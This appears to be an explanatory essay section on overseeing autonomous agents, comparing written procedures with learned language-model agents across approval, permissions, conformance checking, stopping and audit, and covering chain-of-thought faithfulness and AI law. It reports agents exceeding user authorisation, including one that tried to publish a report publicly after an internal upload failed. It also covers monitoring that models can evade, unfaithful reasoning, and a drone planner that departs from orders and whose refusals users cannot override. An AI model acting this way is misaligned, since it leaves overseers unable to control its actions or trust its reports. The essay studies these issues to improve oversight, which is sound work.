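An organisation can estimate how many failures go unnoticed by checking a random sample of runs that produced no signal, as the team with the insurance agent does. A reviewer would expect to find about 6 failures in 1,000 such runs by Agent A and about 16 in 1,000 by Agent B. If a sample of 300 contains no failures, the true rate is probably below 1 percent, since a rate of 1 percent would produce no failures in a sample that size only about 5 percent of the time. This works only if the reviewer can recognise a failure, and a reviewer who applied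 the Robodebt formula again would have confirmed every debt, including the wrong ones.

The 2026 experiments with enforced procedures measured how often agents skipped required steps but still got the right result, which is one kind of hidden failure. These rates apply only to the tasks tested, and they don't show what share of its failures an agent would have reported.

To measure that share directly, researchers could plant known faults, such as a mistyped order number, a wrong entry in the customer's account or a tool that reports every card as expired. They could then give the same cases to a planner and a language-model agent and count the failures and the signals. The results would still cover only faults that somebody had thought of and chosen to test. Ariane's engineers had considered the fault that occurred but judged it impossible.

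## What the comparison implies for overseeing autonomous agents

A person who oversees an agent has five jobs: approving a course of action beforehand, limiting what the agent can do, noticing when it departs from its instructions, stopping it, and working out afterwards what happened. Written procedures and learned policies support these jobs differently.

| Job | What a written procedure supplies | What a learned agent supplies | What is missing |
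|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | A plan that software will carry out | A plan that does not bind it, or one action at a time | Approvers who keep reading |
| Limit | A known set of action sequences | Nothing, unless other software restricts it | A limit on judgement within the permitted actions |
| Notice | A prescribed sequence to compare with the log | A log and sometimes an explanation | A check on whether each step was done well |
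| Stop | Known points at which it is safe to halt | A program that other software can end at any time | A way to undo what has already happened |
| Reconstruct | The rule behind each action | Written reasoning that may be incomplete | Proof that the recorded facts were true |

### Approving a plan or approving each step

Unlike the flight software that surprised its pilots, an HTN planner can show a clerk its whole plan before it acts. If she approves the plan, the software carries out those actions, reports a failure or shows her a new plan.

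A language-model agent can write a plan too, but nothing makes it follow the plan unless other software checks each action against the plan. The usual alternative is to ask the user to approve each action, which gives the user control but requires dozens or hundreds of small decisions a day.

Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of requests for a single action but reject 39 percent of the plans it shows them. The gap suggests that users treat approving a plan as a real decision. It doesn't prove that they read plans more carefully, since some probably reject a plan because they want a different result, not because they have spotted a danger.

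To test approval of single actions directly, the company hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5 percent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

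Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands. The testers stopped only six that the classifier let through, so using both checks would have blocked only 943. People guarding their own files may do better than 13.6 percent, because the testers had nothing of their own to lose and Anthropic was making the case for its own product. But low stakes don't readily explain why refusals became rarer as sessions went on.

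An organisation can expect better oversight from approving one plan that software then enforces than from approving fifty single steps. When nobody can know the steps in advance, as when an agent investigates an unfamiliar fault, people can't approve such a plan, but they can focus on the few actions that are hard to reverse.

### Limits that a procedure cannot set

The refund library limits the agent to six plans because each of its nine actions does one known thing. Suppose the shop replaces find_order with a general action, run_script, because an old order system has no other interface. The library still allows only six plans of five actions each. But the proof that no plan pays a customer twice depends on pay_refund being the only action that can move money, and a script could call the payment service any number of times.

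A shell, which runs any command on a computer, and a web browser cause the same problem. The order of steps stays fixed, but one step can now be almost anything. Permissions must then limit what that step can do. For example, the shop could run the script under an account that can read orders but can't reach the payment service.

Users often give up such limits for convenience. By June 2026, about half the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Anthropic reports that 5 percent had rules allowing any command and another 43 percent had rules allowing any program in a language such as Python, which in practice permits much the same actions. Auto mode suspends these broad rules so that the commands still go through the classifier.

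A sandbox sets a firmer limit, but Anthropic notes that someone has to configure it for each new capability and that it stops isolating the agent once a task needs the network. Auto mode therefore sorts actions by how much harm they can do. The agent may read files freely and may edit files inside the project because version control can restore them. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to the classifier. In an early evaluation, the classifier missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised.

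One blocked action shows why a list of steps is not enough. Claude had to upload a report to an internal drive, and when the upload failed, it tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A procedure with the step "share the report" would not have ruled this out, but a permission to contact only internal servers would have.

Permissions limit which actions an agent can take, but they don't control the order of those actions or the agent's judgement. An agent with permission to pay refunds of up to $200 can pay them to strangers. A fixed order of steps can make the agent check the customer's name before it pays, but if a model decides whether "J. Smith" and "Joan Smith-Lee" are the same customer, it can still decide wrongly.

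Checks on results can catch some of these errors. In an example from Mandl and colleagues, a coding agent must make a payment system reject invalid bank account numbers. Seven conditions determine whether its work may take effect, including that existing tests still pass and that the agent has changed files in only one folder. The team fixes these conditions before the run, and the agent has no permission to edit the tests used to judge its work.

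Even so, none of the seven conditions specifies whether the system should accept account numbers in lower-case letters, so two versions of the code could pass every check and treat the same customer differently. Someone can add a condition after noticing the difference, but that helps only with later changes. Mandl and colleagues recommend giving agents mainly work whose results are much easier to check than to produce. Otherwise, the check depends on a person's judgement, and the model is an assistant rather than an autonomous agent.

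### Comparing the log with the procedure

Conformance checking is a method from process mining, the analysis of records that business software leaves behind. It compares what happened in each case with what a procedure prescribes. Rehse, Grohs and colleagues (2025), in *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking*, describe alignment as the current state of the art. The software searches for the permitted sequence closest to the log. It then marks each action as a match, as missing from the log or as extra. Missing and extra actions have a cost, which gives the case a score called fitness:

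fitness = 1 − (cost of the best alignment) / (cost if nothing matched)

For example, an agent might refund two customers who each gave an order number, but skip the name check on ticket A and close ticket B before writing to the customer.

| Prescribed action | Ticket A | Ticket B |
|---|---|---|
| find_order | match | match |
| match_name | missing | match |
| pay_refund | match | match |
| write_to_customer | match | missing here |
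| close_ticket | match | match |
| none | | extra write_to_customer |

If each missing or extra action counts as one deviation, ticket A has one deviation. If none of its actions matched the procedure, the four recorded actions would be extra and the five prescribed ones missing, for a total of nine deviations. Its fitness is therefore 1 − 1/9, or about 0.89. Ticket B has two deviations out of a possible 10, so its fitness is 0.80.

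The harmless change of order therefore scores worse than the skipped check that could send money to a stranger. The shop can correct this by setting a higher penalty for missing the actions that matter. If the penalty for a missing match_name is 10, ticket A falls to 0.44 and ticket B rises to 0.89.

Averages can hide such cases. If ten tickets in a thousand look like ticket A and the rest are perfect, the average fitness is 0.999 with every deviation weighted equally. A supervisor who sees only that figure would not know that ten customers got money without a name check, so the software should also list the violations.

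If a learned agent has no prescribed sequence, the software has nothing to align the agent's log with. But a company can check single rules, such as "match_name comes before pay_refund" or "pay_refund occurs at most once". Such rules can cover much of an ordinary policy. Kang and colleagues found that 67 percent of their airline's rules, and nearly all of the shop's and the telephone company's, require some step such as identification or confirmation. Software can often check for that step when the agent proposes a change to an account, though this is too late for most of the telephone company's faults.

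*AgentLTL* (2026) adapts conformance checking to language-model agents. It describes two example runs in which an agent answers the same question about a program's code. In the first, the agent searches the code and reads the relevant file. In the second, it gives the same answer without looking anything up. Both answers are correct, but only the first is based on evidence a reviewer can inspect.

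Asking another model to judge an agent's log is a poor substitute for explicit rules. In *ContractEval*, Singh, Kumar and colleagues (2026) planted skipped checks, wrong branches and similar faults in a set of procedures. Model judges missed many of these faults, even when they could see what the agent had done. Software that compared the required steps with the actual ones found every fault, but only when the researchers supplied correct lists of both. The results were less reliable when a model had to extract those lists from the text. Singh and colleagues say their method makes compliance auditable but does not guarantee it.

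Few organisations use conformance checking today, even for work done by people. Rehse and colleagues attribute this partly to its computing time, the lack of written process models and its focus on the order of steps. The server that releases one instruction at a time would remove the second obstacle for agents, since the company must write the procedure down before the server can release it. But a perfect fitness score would still not show that the agent read a customer's message correctly.

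### Stopping an agent, and agents that stop themselves

Software can end a learned agent's run at any moment, and a written rule can specify when. Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user after its classifier has blocked three actions in a row or twenty in a session. If no user is available, the program ends.

Ending the program is not always safe, since a refund agent might halt after taking back a kettle but before sending the new one. Whoever writes a procedure can mark the points where it is safe to stop and add steps that undo earlier ones, such as a cancellation for each booking. Actions that cannot be undone need a check beforehand.

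A supervisor may also fail to order an agent to stop. In *R-HTN*, Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo (2026) cite experiments in which people controlling several drones at once often failed to reroute them when the airspace ahead became restricted. Their hierarchical planner therefore checks its plan against standing directives, such as "stay out of danger zones", and may depart from its orders to follow those directives.

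A directive is a function δ that returns "true" for any state it forbids. Before the agent carries out an action a in state s, it tests both the current state, δ(s), and the state the action should lead to, δ(a(s)). If either is true, one version of the agent stops and waits for a new command. An adaptive version instead takes the permitted action that brings it closest to its goal, then continues.

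Muñoz-Avila and colleagues compared both with an obedient agent that ignores the directives. In each simulated episode, five drones flew to assigned places on a 20-by-20 grid with ten danger zones, which could move at random. Each drone started with 38 points and lost 1 for an ordinary step and 20 for a step into, within or out of a zone.

| Agent | Destinations reached, out of 5 | Violations per episode |
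|---|---|---|
| Obedient | 2–3 | 4–6 |
| Stops and waits | 2–2.5 | 0 |
| Adaptive | 4–4.5 | 0 |

The adaptive agent reached the most destinations because the others either gave up at the first obstacle or flew into zones that used up their points. There were no violations largely because of the design, in which every action had exactly one known result, the agent always had the zones' locations, and no zone could appear on top of a drone. A drone that the wind can blow sideways would also need a rule for how much risk to accept, which Muñoz-Avila and colleagues leave to later work.

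An agent that follows written rules is harder to predict from its orders, but its behavior is easy to explain. A supervisor who expects the shortest route will see a detour, but can check the log for the rule that caused it. That explanation is less useful when two rules conflict, because the agent then picks one arbitrarily. For example, a shop might forbid its agent to issue refunds without a matching name or to leave requests open for more than two days. If a name doesn't match and no supervisor answers in that time, the shop's clerk can't tell which rule the agent will break.

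Users also cannot override the agent's refusal. Muñoz-Avila and colleagues list an override, along with explanations for the user, as future work. Until that work is done, the person who writes the directives has more control over the agent than the person who gives it orders.

### Reconstructing events

Mandl and colleagues propose a record of each run that holds the starting situation, the agent's steps, the result of each check and the final situation. It also holds the instructions and the model's version, settings and permissions. With this record, an auditor can establish what the agent did and why the software accepted the result without repeating the run.

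A planner's log can also record the method behind each action. A learned agent has no such method to record, but its log can include its chain of thought, the reasoning that many language models write out before they act or answer.

*CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) warns against reading a model's chain of thought as an account of what happened inside the model. It estimates that about a quarter of recent papers that use chain-of-thought reasoning treat it as a way to interpret the model. Among papers on autonomous systems, 17 out of 27 did.

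Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested 15 models with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. For example, they asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River, in India, lies south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model almost always correctly answered no, citing India's location in the northern hemisphere. When they asked whether the salt flat lies south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 63 percent of runs. In one of those runs, it argued that "south of" means little for places on different continents.

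When a model gives contradictory answers to a pair of questions, its argument for each can look plausible on its own. The contradiction is visible only when both are compared, and an auditor normally has just one. The researchers found this pattern in 13 percent of the pairs for GPT-4o mini, but in only two pairs for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning. They suspect that the models lean towards yes or no and then justify that answer, though the wording of a question may also affect which facts a model recalls.

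Other tests give more reason for confidence. METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025) describes an experiment in which models received math problems too hard for them, along with a clue to the answer. Some clues were so complex that the models could use them only by working through them in writing. In 21,272 runs with these complex clues, METR found only three in which the model plausibly neither mentioned the clue nor showed how it worked the clue out.

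*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) similarly objects to tests that count reasoning as unfaithful whenever it leaves out a hint. A model can omit something without misrepresenting the rest of its reasoning. In practice, an overseer needs to know whether the written reasoning reveals the behaviour that matters.

METR's automatic detector identified 99.3 percent of the runs in which a model had used a clue and cleared 96.2 percent of the others. These are good results, but a detector this accurate would still raise many false alarms if misconduct were rare. If one run in a thousand involved misconduct, 100,000 runs would include 100 real cases. The detector would catch about 99 of them and flag about 3,800 runs without misconduct, so only about one alarm in 39 would be real.

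The detector did nearly as well on clues so simple that the models didn't need to write anything down. One likely reason is that a correct answer to a very hard problem looks suspicious without a derivation. A refund agent's decision that two names match wouldn't look suspicious without one. Written reasoning may therefore be better evidence of elaborate schemes than of the careless routine steps that procedures are mainly meant to control.

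The chain of thought may also become less informative in newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and the company found Astra less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI still concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

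One way to oversee an agent is to check a record of its actions. Anthropic's classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, so that the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. It can block a harmful action even when the agent's stated reasons sound innocent, but a monitor that reads the agent's reasoning can catch a harmful aim behind actions that look normal. Neither gives an auditor a rule that determined the action, whereas a planner's log does.

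### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act covers several of the overseer's jobs in its requirements for high-risk systems, such as those that select job applicants or decide who is entitled to public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, and the organisations that use them must generally keep the logs for at least six months. Article 14 requires a design that lets people understand the system's limits, notice anomalies, stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, override that output, and stop the system in a safe state.

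These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. A shop's refund agent would normally not count as high-risk.

Neither article requires a prescribed sequence of steps, so a company could keep a complete log of a learned agent's actions and still have no prescribed steps to compare it with. A person who approves every request without reading it would do little to serve the purpose of Article 14, even if they could stop the agent with a button.

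Most US state AI laws cover particular uses, such as deepfakes, hiring and chatbots, but a few apply to the companies that develop the most powerful models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that describes how they use outside assessors, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. An outside assessor can examine whether a developer follows its framework, but this checks the company's procedures rather than the steps an individual agent takes.

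The AI Act may also leave out some of the simplest written procedures. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules defined entirely by people but includes systems that draw inferences from encoded knowledge, which probably covers an HTN planner. The duties on logging and human oversight could therefore not apply to a fixed formula like the one behind Robodebt, even though they would apply to a learned system that calculated the same debts.
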